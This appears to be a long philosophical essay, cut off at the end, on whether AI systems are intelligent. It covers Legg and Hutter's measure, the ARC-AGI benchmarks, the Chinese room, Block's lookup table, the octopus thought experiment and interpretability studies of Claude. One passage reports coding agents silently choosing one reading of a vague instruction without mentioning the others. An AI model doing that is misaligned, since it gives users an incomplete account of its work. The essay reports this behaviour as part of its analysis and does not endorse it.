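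Suppose there were only three environments, of 1, 2 and 3 bits, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist that scores 1 in the simplest and 0 in the others gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A generalist that scores 0.6 in all three gets 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525, so it ranks higher without a perfect score in any environment. A specialist that scores 1 in the 3-bit environment and 0 in the others would get only 0.125.

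Legg and Hutter applied their measure to Deep Blue. Chess takes many bits to describe, so it has little weight in the measure, and Deep Blue could do nothing else. They ranked it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards and usually repeats the best one, because that program would learn something in a huge number of simple environments. They added that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers modified it.

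The formula gives more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. A polynomial that gives 58 as the next number fits the first four just as well, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test. An agent that tries simple explanations first will do well in simple environments, which raises its score under the formula.

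The formula also doesn't reward luck. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn. If you say "yes", you get the note; if you say "no", he keeps it. After a dozen rounds any sensible person would say "yes", but the stranger secretly plans to shoot anyone who says it in the thirteenth round. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and live. The measure averages over so many environments that the sensible player still scores higher overall.

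Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't refer to thought, understanding or consciousness. Ned Block had imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. He used it to show, much as Searle did with his Chinese room, that good output needn't come from intelligence. Legg and Hutter replied that they "simply do not care" how a machine gets its results if it can solve a huge range of problems. They also argued that if understanding measurably affects what a machine can do, the formula already measures it in part.

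Floridi's theory of enveloping implies that a machine without understanding should do worse in environments that nobody has prepared for it, and a broad enough set of tests would show whether it does. If understanding makes no difference anywhere, he can still say that it matters to what a machine *is*, but it would be hard to say what the machine can't do without it.

Nobody can compute an exact score on this measure, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that turning the definition into a practical test isn't straightforward. Scores also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small, but even ten extra bits would divide an environment's weight by 1,024. Deep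 Blue would score much higher in a language with a built-in command for chess.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is understandable, because a hospital choosing a diagnostic system wants to know how well it works with patients, whose cases aren't simple. An agent could score highly across millions of toy worlds and still be useless on a ward.

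### Learning a skill and having one

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks performance of this kind is the wrong thing to measure, because a system with enough practice, or enough rules written by programmers, can become very good at one task without being able to pick up another. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differ from the ones it has met. If two players became equally good at an unfamiliar card game, one after five hands and the other after fifty thousand, they would score the same on a test of skill, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent.

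*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that intelligence is a process and skill is the output of that process. He means a different process from Floridi's. Chollet is interested in how efficiently a system learns, which for the card players can be measured by counting the hands they need to learn the game. He doesn't ask whether they understand it, so he still defines intelligence by performance, specifically performance at learning.

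The tests based on this definition are called ARC-AGI, after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the first version, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), language models that answered straight away did badly for years, and models that reason at length before answering were the first to make substantial progress.

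ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder rules. People take about five minutes to solve a puzzle, up from half a minute on the previous version. In that year's competition, which limited entrants' computing power, the winning team from NVIDIA solved 24% of the puzzles, partly by training a small model on artificial ones. A year later, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that leading AIs passed the existing tests easily.

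The foundation was already suspicious of this success. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, the numbers ARC's data files use for those colours, though nobody had given it the numbering. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. It came to believe that developers, deliberately or not, had trained their models on so many similar puzzles that there was little left to work out. Chollet's definition would attribute skill gained this way to experience rather than intelligence.

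### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven controls. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and the ones used for scoring are unpublished and deliberately unlike the 25 public ones.

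The score depends on the number of actions a player takes. If a typical successful human finishes a level in 10 actions and the AI needs 20, it gets (10/20)² = 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. A model can reason for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score, but trying things at random lowers it sharply.

At the launch, the foundation reported that humans could solve 100% of the games and that no leading AI scored 1%. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two finished, so the 100% means that each game can be solved by some people, which is not what the AI scores measure. OpenAI later estimated, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The gap was still very large, but it closed within six months.

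| Model | ARC Prize's minimal set-up | Set-up that lets the model keep more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at launch) | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (13.3% on the public games) | 38.3% on the public games |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The difference between the two columns comes from the harness, the software that passes the game's screens to the model and controls what information it keeps between moves. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the earliest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, the score on the public games nearly tripled.

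In September the foundation tested Astra with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation's own harness lets a model keep any notes it writes, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to manage with these. The other harness uses OpenAI's memory features. With those, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, which suggests that memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning.

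People have good reason to suspect that a harness, rather than the model, is responsible for a high score. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University wrote a harness with strategies for particular games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a harness that its makers say raised Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. But letting a model keep a record of its own reasoning doesn't give it a strategy for any game. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and nobody thought this made their scores unfair.

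### What Chollet's side can still say

ARC Prize admits it was wrong to expect that AIs would need many more actions than people even when they could finish the games. The benchmark measures efficiency by counting actions, and with OpenAI's memory features, Astra took fewer than the typical successful human on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up during play, recording where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

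Chollet can't easily dismiss this, because Semafor reported at the launch that he said any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. He could reply that the score leaves out part of his definition. It covers only what Astra did inside each game, not what it met in training, which might have included a vast number of similar games. If so, Astra resembles the card player who has already played fifty thousand hands. People also bring experience, since every adult has spent years moving objects around, but they need far less practice than a language model. This is his best reply, but it needs evidence. Gemini's colour numbering was evidence of this kind, but ARC Prize's account of Astra mentions nothing like it.

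Cost is a weaker objection. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while a human tester earned roughly $13 a game, plus $5 for each one completed. But Chollet's definition concerns experience rather than money, and the prices of AI models tend to fall.

ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are limited because they are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals that somebody designed, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted by Information Age, says that the benchmark measures one part of general intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) had warned in June that Chollet's approach risked measuring skill at one class of puzzle. That risk is as good a reason for caution about Astra's success as it was about the machines' earlier failures.

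Sceptics like Chollet should therefore give up the claim, which the launch scores seemed to support, that language models can only retrieve what they have learned and can't work out anything new. They can still hold a much narrower doubt about whether the models would learn as efficiently in a new job, where nobody has designed the task and the goal may change halfway through.

### The case that general intelligence has arrived

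Before Astra came out, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) had already answered yes to the question in the title of their Nature commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* identifies the four authors as two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. The linguist, Leon Bergen, is not the Benjamin Bergen who helped run the Turing test.

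Their main argument is that we should require of machines only what we require of people. Nobody is good at everything, and we call people generally intelligent even if they have never made a discovery. So a machine doesn't have to be perfect, humanlike, or better than every human. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes their three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next is olympiad medals and PhD-level work in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They argue that leading language models have reached the first two, and that few humans reach the third.

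The argument works well against anyone who sets a standard for machines that most people would fail. It is less convincing as a reason to apply a test that works for people to a model. A student who wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad can nearly always follow a recipe or plan a trip, because in people these abilities tend to go together. Legg and Hutter pointed out that a computer might get a respectable IQ score from a bundle of programs written for IQ questions and be nearly useless at anything else. A language model is much more than such a bundle, but its medals are evidence of general ability only to the extent that its abilities go together as a person's do, which has to be checked separately.

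Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, comes to a similar conclusion from another direction. In his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he argues that intelligence is fundamentally prediction, in both brains and language models. Legg and Hutter had already noted that a program that predicted dialogue extremely well could pass the Turing test, since a player fails by producing a sentence that would be improbable for a human. They also mentioned the doubt that such a program would easily become a general-purpose intelligence. Unlike them, Agüera y Arcas also makes a claim about how intelligent results come about, because prediction happens inside a system. Floridi would therefore have to explain why prediction on that scale isn't a kind of understanding.

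### Who moved the bar?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuses people like Chen and his co-authors of lowering the standard for AGI. He says AGI originally stood for generality, but some people now equate it with doing a large share of paid work and others with high scores on benchmarks. A benchmark tests particular abilities under controlled conditions, so success on it doesn't entail general intelligence. His logic is sound, but it would apply to any set of tests, however long. If no set of results could ever be enough, he is using "intelligence" to mean something that performance can't show, and he should say what else it requires.

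Chen and his colleagues make the opposite complaint. In their view, a hypothesis is dogma rather than science if it always predicts failure just beyond what machines can currently do and is revised each time they succeed. History partly supports them. Arithmetic and a good memory once counted as signs of intelligence, then chess did, then conversation, and each stopped counting after machines mastered it. The foundation behind ARC-AGI has replaced its benchmark twice, and in its report it calls the gap between AI and human-level intelligence "definitionally a moving target".

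Sceptics sometimes have a good reason to change what they count as a sign of intelligence. People used chess as a test because they thought nobody could play it well without a broad ability to plan and reason. Deep Blue showed that this was false, so it was right to drop the test. It would also be right to drop ARC-AGI-2 if models beat it by training on similar puzzles. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't invent that qualification to discount Astra. The complaint about changing the test is fair when a sceptic treats a test as decisive while machines fail it, but can't say what was wrong with it once they pass.

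Some people think a machine is intelligent only if it gets its answers in the right way. For them, results on the Turing test or ARC-AGI-3 can't settle the question. But they still have to explain what the right way is, and why a machine that gets the same answers another way should not count as intelligent.

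## Why might the right output not be enough?

Philosophers who think a machine could pass every test without being intelligent usually argue by describing such a machine. The best-known examples are a man with a rule book, a table that holds every possible conversation and an octopus listening in on a telegraph cable. These examples concern different things, though people often treat them as versions of one argument.

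### The man in the room

In the late 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale had a program that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, is served one burnt to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story didn't say so. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) called this view "strong AI" and tested it by imagining himself doing the program's work by hand.

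He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. A rule book in English tells him which symbols to hand out when he sees symbols of certain shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story and another a set of questions, and they call what he hands back the answers. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he has no idea that they concern a hamburger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the reasoning roughly like this:

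1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle's conclusion is narrower than people often assume. He thought that machines can obviously think, because brains are machines, and denied only that running a program could ever be enough by itself. He compared thinking to photosynthesis, which might be possible without chlorophyll but still needs some chemistry that does the same job. He meant the argument to cover any Turing machine, so by his reasoning the arithmetic inside a language model would give it no more understanding than Schank's program had. Floridi's paragraph about Turing machines left out this argument.

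According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rule book, the notes and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

But something inside a person can do what the person can't. In Jack Copeland's example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, parts of our brains solve the equations that let us catch a cricket ball, even if we can't solve them ourselves. David Cole suggests asking the Chinese room "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers wouldn't give Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone in the room understands the questions, it is somebody other than Searle, so we can't conclude much from his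 not understanding Chinese.

Searle rightly objected that the systems reply begs the question. The only reason to believe in a second mind is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. The reply shows that he hasn't proved understanding is absent, but it gives no reason to think any is present.

The slowness of the man in the Chinese room may also mislead us. If a language model uses a trillion weights for each word, it needs about two trillion additions and multiplications per word, and a man doing one a second would take over 60,000 years to produce one word. Paul and Patricia Churchland imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Light does consist of them, but a hand moves far too slowly to make visible ones. If we picture a man shuffling paper in the Chinese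 room and see no understanding, it may be just as unsafe to conclude that nothing in the room understands.

According to the robot reply, the room understands nothing because it is isolated from the world. If the computer sat inside a robot with a camera and arms, it could connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle pointed out that anyone who says this has already conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this, and the symbols still mean nothing to him. Jerry Fodor replied that a man passing notes may be the wrong kind of link between a camera and a program, though he admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was.

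Searle has the same difficulty with brains, because he said that they have the causal powers that produce understanding but not which powers these are. Zenon Pylyshyn mocked this by supposing that surgeons replace your brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the cells did. He wrote that you would go on talking just as you do now, except that at some point you would stop meaning anything by it. Anyone who finds that absurd has to accept that chips can produce understanding too. Searle could accept that the meaning would stop, but the Chinese room gives him no way to tell when.

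### A table of every conversation

Searle wrote about understanding, but Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) is about intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason. Block began with the best behavioural definition he could construct: a system has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone might say to it, not just the questions a judge happens to ask. He then described a machine that fits this definition.

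Block imagined a machine whose programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side makes only sensible remarks. To keep the character consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the judge answers, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". Floridi later used the toaster to disparage digital artefacts in general.

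Nobody could build this table. Take a conversation of only 1,000 characters, about 170 words, typed with 30 symbols: the letters, a space and three punctuation marks. There are 30 possibilities for the first character, 30 × 30 for the first two, and for all of them

30^1000 = 10^(1000 × 1.477) ≈ 10^1477.

A lookup table for 1,000-character Turing test conversations would be too large to build, even if it left out gibberish. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that ordinary English carries roughly one bit of information per character, which would leave about 2^1000, or 10^301, conversations. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, notes that the table needs to list only the judge's side, because that fixes the replies. If the judge types half the characters and sticks to ordinary English, the table still needs 2^500,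 or about 10^150, entries, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Block knew this, and estimated that an hour's test would require 10^1500 strings. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That reply is fair if the claim is meant as a definition. For example, if someone defines a human being as a featherless biped, the mere possibility of a plucked chicken shows that the definition is wrong.

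But Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whose view McDermott reports, argue that Turing never offered a definition. He claimed only that a machine that does well in the imitation game thinks, and he needed this to be true only of machines that can exist, so an impossible table is not a counterexample. The arithmetic even supports Turing's claim, because a machine that fits inside a building and copes with any conversation can't be looking up whole conversations. It must find replies in some far more compact way, though the arithmetic doesn't show whether that way amounts to thinking.

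One could therefore add to the definition that the machine must not need an astronomically large store. Block replied that this concedes his point, since it is a condition on what happens inside the machine.

McDermott has a different objection. If scientists had a program that modelled a human mind, an automatic procedure could work out its reply to every possible remark in advance and store the results in a table, so nobody would have to invent Aunt Bertha's lines. The table would be an optimised version of the program, so he thinks that anyone who credits the program with mental states should credit the table with them too. This seems too generous, because a pupil who recites from memory that 7 × 8 is 56 isn't multiplying, even if she did multiply when she first worked out the answer.

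*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues the opposite, that whether the machine is intelligent depends on its linguistic behaviour, not on the nature of its inner processes. One could point out, for instance, that a lookup table finished last year couldn't answer questions about this morning's news. Block had considered that case and answered that someone who had spent 25 years on a desert island would be equally ignorant and no less intelligent.

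Ned Block defended a view he called *psychologism*, which holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. He argued that we already judge people this way. Suppose Jones plays two grandmasters at once and repeats each one's moves against the other. We would think he was a brilliant player until we learned his method.

Block concluded only that one way of producing good replies does not count as intelligent. He did not require a machine to work as a brain does, and he thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians because their minds worked differently. He also rejected the idea that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its designers. If they gave it general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence would be its own, just as ours belongs to us and not to our parents. He said the table lacks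 a certain "richness", and wished he could say more about what that was. A language model may or may not have this richness, so Floridi can't use Block's toaster comparison to support his own.

### The octopus on the cable

Computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a different argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), about what a system learns from. They imagine two English speakers who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through a cable on the seabed. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It can't see anything the messages are about, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers in her place. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander writes that a bear is chasing him and asks what to do with only some sticks, the octopus has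 no useful advice, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick and has read no message like this one.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and something outside language that a speaker wants to convey. They argue that a system given only the form has nothing from which to learn what the speaker wants to convey. They were writing about the language models of the time, which learned from text alone.

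One reply is that text carries much of the world's structure. Someone who had never seen a country could draw a rough map of it from its train timetables, because towns with short journeys between them are mostly close together. Likewise, the octopus might work out from enough messages that coconuts fall, float and crack, and that people can hold sticks, sharpen them and burn them. It might then combine these facts to suggest a sharp stick or a fire.

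Bender and Koller can answer that a map without place names could be a map of anywhere. But people also use words for things they have never come across. Most of us have never detected a quark, but our word still refers to quarks because it came from physicists and reached us through other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hilary Putnam and others came to think that meaning depends on causal connections with the world. A language model has an indirect connection, through all the people who wrote about coconuts after seeing some. It isn't obvious that this is enough, since a parrot's words also reach it through people.

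The other reply is that the technology has changed. Leading models now take in images, and AI agents run programs and observe the results. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't apply as it stands to these systems, because it was about training on form alone, and they allowed that other kinds of data could supply some meaning. Searle's argument still applies, if it works at all, because a picture reaches a computer as numbers, so on his view adding a camera wouldn't produce understanding.

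Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears, but this doesn't show whether they understand it because, unlike the octopus, they were trained on many accounts of bear attacks.

### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended both the systems reply and the robot reply to Searle. He agreed with Floridi that a thing can do a job well without understanding it, which he called *competence without comprehension*. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he found it throughout nature. Termites, for example, build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan. Turing showed that arithmetic can also be done without comprehension. The clerks once employed as "computers" could follow instructions without knowing the purpose of their sums, and a machine could do the same without even having the concept of a sum.

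Dennett and Floridi disagree about what comprehension is. Dennett thinks it is made of more competence, arranged in layers, with some parts checking, correcting and using what others produce. In his view, the parts at the bottom understand nothing, those higher up sort of understand, and real understanding doesn't suddenly begin at any point. For example, a four-year-old who says her mother is a doctor knows that doctors make people better, but not what a medical degree is. She will know a little more next year, and nobody could identify the day she began to understand what she was saying.

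Floridi instead draws a sharp line and doesn't put machines on the scale at all. Searle was more explicit. He said that he understood French less well than English, and German less well still, but that a computer's understanding of a story is zero.

Dennett's best argument comes from evolution. Creatures that understand things descend by small steps from creatures that understood nothing, so Floridi and Searle have to explain why machines couldn't come to understand things the same way. But Dennett's view doesn't specify which competences add up to comprehension, or how many it takes. A million thermostats wired together understand no more than one does. His view replaces the question of whether a machine understands with the questions of how much it understands and what, and we still have to answer those for each machine.

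### Attempting, failing and revising

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) argues that intelligence is the activity of attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished proof or painting is only a trace of that activity. Language models learn mostly from such traces, because few people record their abandoned drafts.

They distinguish three ways in which a machine can match a person. *Weak equivalence* means that the outputs match. *Hard equivalence* means that the machine uses the same step-by-step procedure, built from the same basic operations, which they think no language model needs to do. *Strong equivalence* falls between the two and means that both processes have the same seven features, however brains and computers produce them. They then judge nine kinds of AI system, from simple prompting methods to coding agents and systems that automate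 research. A system "only displays" a feature if its output makes the feature seem present when it isn't.

| Feature | Example in people | The nine kinds of AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Generative trial and revision | A mathematician tries many approaches and abandons most. | All carry it out, though reasoning models without tools do so only on hard tasks. |
| Temporal extension | A scientist returns to one problem for years and builds on earlier attempts. | All only display it. |
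| Engagement with uncertainty | Someone notices that a question is badly posed and holds off from answering. | All only display it. |
| Feedback with the medium | A painter changes course because of what appears on the canvas. | Seven carry it out; two lack it. |
| Value-laden framing | An expert decides which problems are worth solving. | Research systems only display it; the other eight lack it. |
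| Social and dialogical accountability | A researcher has to answer colleagues' objections. | Four only display it; five lack it. |
| Formative dimension | Practice changes what kind of scientist or artist someone becomes. | Three only display it; six lack it. |

By this count, AI systems show two of the seven features. Richardson and colleagues stress that none of the systems frames its own problem, because a person always supplies the objective. When an instruction is vague, coding agents usually choose one reading without mentioning that others were possible. If a test then fails, they change their plan but not their interpretation of the task.

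These verdicts are judgements by the researchers, who propose tests to check them but haven't run any. In one proposed test, a person or machine gets a related problem in a later session, without notes from the earlier one, and the testers see whether the same mistakes recur.

The standard also seems stricter for machines than for living things. An AI agent that reads back its own notes gets no credit for temporal extension, because the solver itself has to carry what it learned. Yet Richardson and colleagues give ants' trails as their biological example of that feature, and they accept the slime that a slime mould leaves behind as a form of memory. If a trail can be part of an ant colony's process, it's hard to see why a file can't be part of an agent's. They also count a person's years of practice but judge AI systems as deployed, which leaves out the training in which a model tried, failed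 and changed. And a woman whose amnesia prevents her from forming new memories would do badly on two of the seven features, though she might still reason as well as anyone else.

Their best example of good output from the wrong process is Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But when researchers removed the instructions or made them misleading, it often still predicted the same choices, which suggests that it doesn't use the instructions' meaning. They found this by changing the input and watching the output, so a difference in process may well show up in behaviour if people test widely enough. Block's table would pass every such test, but only because it is so large that it couldn't exist.

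### Consciousness, meaning and intelligence

Searle's 1980 argument was about meaning. It was meant to show that a program can't give symbols *intentionality*, the philosophers' word for being about something, as a thought about Manhattan is about Manhattan. By 2010 he was saying it also showed that a program isn't enough for consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that the original argument doesn't directly support this. The man in the room is conscious the whole time but doesn't understand Chinese. A robot might be as conscious as a dog and understand no language, and unless understanding requires consciousness, a program might understand a language without experiencing anything.

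Bender and Koller's octopus also doesn't know what the words on the cable mean. But Bender and Koller stipulate at the start of the story that it is hyper-intelligent, and presumably it feels things. The story therefore can't be used to prove that language models aren't intelligent.

Block's table is the opposite case. It has no intelligence, but its sentences mean something, as a book's do, because the programmers meant something by them. Richardson and colleagues are also concerned with intelligence. They find their cycle of trial and revision in a slime mould, which has no nervous system, so something could evidently go through that cycle without grasping any meaning.

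One can accept Searle's conclusion and still call machines intelligent. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022), in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, define computational intelligence as the ability to learn from data how to solve a task efficiently and accurately. They argue that a system can do this without understanding the data or the task, and that we can explain what it does without supposing that it understands anything. Floridi agrees that machines can perform tasks without understanding them, but he disagrees that they should be called intelligent.

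Even if the Chinese room argument succeeds, it supports only Floridi's claim that computers don't understand. It doesn't show that they lack consciousness, or that intelligence requires understanding.

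## Do today's AI systems get their results without thinking?

Searle meant his argument to cover every possible program, so nothing researchers find inside a computer could refute it. But the claim that language models merely continue familiar patterns of words is about what happens inside particular machines, so experiments could show that it is false, or true only for some tasks.

### What would count as evidence

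Suppose a child says that 36 + 59 is 95 and her teacher wonders whether she worked it out. The teacher can look at the child's scratch paper, change one of the numbers to see whether her answer changes correctly, or ask her how she did it. Researchers can do all of this with a language model, and they can also change the numbers inside the network while it is computing.

If thinking is the inner process of forming, relating and testing ideas, then the most direct evidence for it would be intermediate results. A model that thinks about a question should work through steps, and altering a step should change the answer to the one that follows from the altered step. The model should also use the same internal process for problems that share a structure but look different. It would count against thinking if a model only retrieved a memorised phrase, could recite a definition but not use it, or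 applied unrelated rules to two batches of problems that obey the same law.

Researchers have to show that the network uses the relevant information, not just that it contains it, since even an encyclopaedia contains the name of every state capital. They usually do this by changing the information inside the network and watching what happens to the output. A model's written account of its reasoning is weaker evidence, because the account can be wrong even when the reasoning took place.

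### Floridi's case that the reasoning is only apparent

In December 2025, Floridi, Morley and colleagues published *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi's most detailed account of how language models work. It examines abduction, which is inference from an effect to a likely cause. For example, someone who comes home to a wet lawn might conclude that it has rained. A careful person then compares this explanation with others, such as a sprinkler, and picks the best.

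Chatbots appear to perform abduction, which means coming up with possible explanations and choosing the best one. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a chatbot may suggest a weak battery or thick engine oil, then settle on the battery. Floridi and colleagues argue that the chatbot doesn't understand cars and is stringing together probable sentences, which it can do because its training text contained many explanations of this kind. They conclude that language models run on chance and probability at their core, and only appear to perform abduction.

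The word "stochastic" can't support that conclusion. The software may pick each token by chance, but the probabilities come from a fixed calculation, and anyone can remove the chance by always taking the most probable token. Floridi and colleagues mention this option but reply that the process is still stochastic in effect, because training began with random weights and captured the frequencies and correlations in the text. That reply explains the calculation's origin rather than what it does.

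Their more informative claim is that a model generates text without deliberately testing hypotheses or consulting a *world model*, an internal representation of how things are or work. They write that a person who sees smoke infers a real fire, whereas a language model that reads "smoke" predicts the word "fire". They also expect that a model will often fail when someone changes the format of a familiar problem, because it has learned the template and not the reasoning. Both claims are testable, but the paper reports no experiments.

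Floridi and colleagues accept that models recombine what they have learned in novel ways, but prefer to call this statistical inference, so part of the dispute is about what to call it. They also write that each new version of GPT has added nothing extraordinary apart from scale and broader training data. This leaves out training by reward, which had impressed Floridi in 2023 and can favour a correct answer even if hardly anyone has written it before.

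They do discuss the hidden reasoning that newer models write before they answer, and point out that the models still produce it one token at a time. That is true, but a mathematician also writes a proof one symbol at a time, so writing this way doesn't rule out thinking. Finding out what a model does between tokens requires examining its internal computation.

### Texas, a rabbit and a sum

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron in a language model typically responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. So the researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, trained a substitute model that is easier to interpret and roughly reproduces Claude's computations. It has 30 million *features*,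 many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a rhyme. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features strengthened or weakened which others. This gave them only a hypothesis about Claude, which they tested by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

In one example, researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude answered "Austin", which it could have memorised as a phrase. In the trace, however, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and put California features in their place, Claude answered "Sacramento". Texas was therefore the kind of intermediate step that the first test requires. There was also a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut and a two-step chain at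 the same time.

Given the first line of a rhyming poem, ending in "grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise, since it writes one token at a time and could wait until the last word to look for a rhyme. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote towards "habit" instead. The same change at any other position had no effect. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted a planned word of their choice, and Claude ended the line with that word 70% of the time, usually with a sentence that led up to it.

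To add 36 and 59, Claude ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated that the sum was somewhere near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5, and combining the two results gave 95. This is a method, though not one taught in schools, and the model also used part of it in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where the next entry was an end time, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal started in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

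Another experiment bears on Floridi's claim that language models work on the form of texts and not on their meaning. The researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with the features for "synonym" from an English prompt, Claude gave a suitable synonym in each language. Claude has learned something more abstract than the patterns of any one language. A defender of Floridi could say that it learned these links from form alone, since the training text contains plenty of translations, and that may well be true.

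These are case studies, and the researchers chose the ones that worked. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it doesn't explain why the network attends to some earlier words and not others. They found planned rhymes in about half the poems they examined. Some interventions also required unnaturally strong activity, such as six times the normal level for the swap to synonyms. So the experiments show that a language model can plan and use intermediate steps, but not how often it does.

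That refutes the claim that such models never do anything of the kind. Floridi and colleagues don't discuss these experiments, although Lindsey and colleagues published them nine months earlier.

### A workspace for words the model might say

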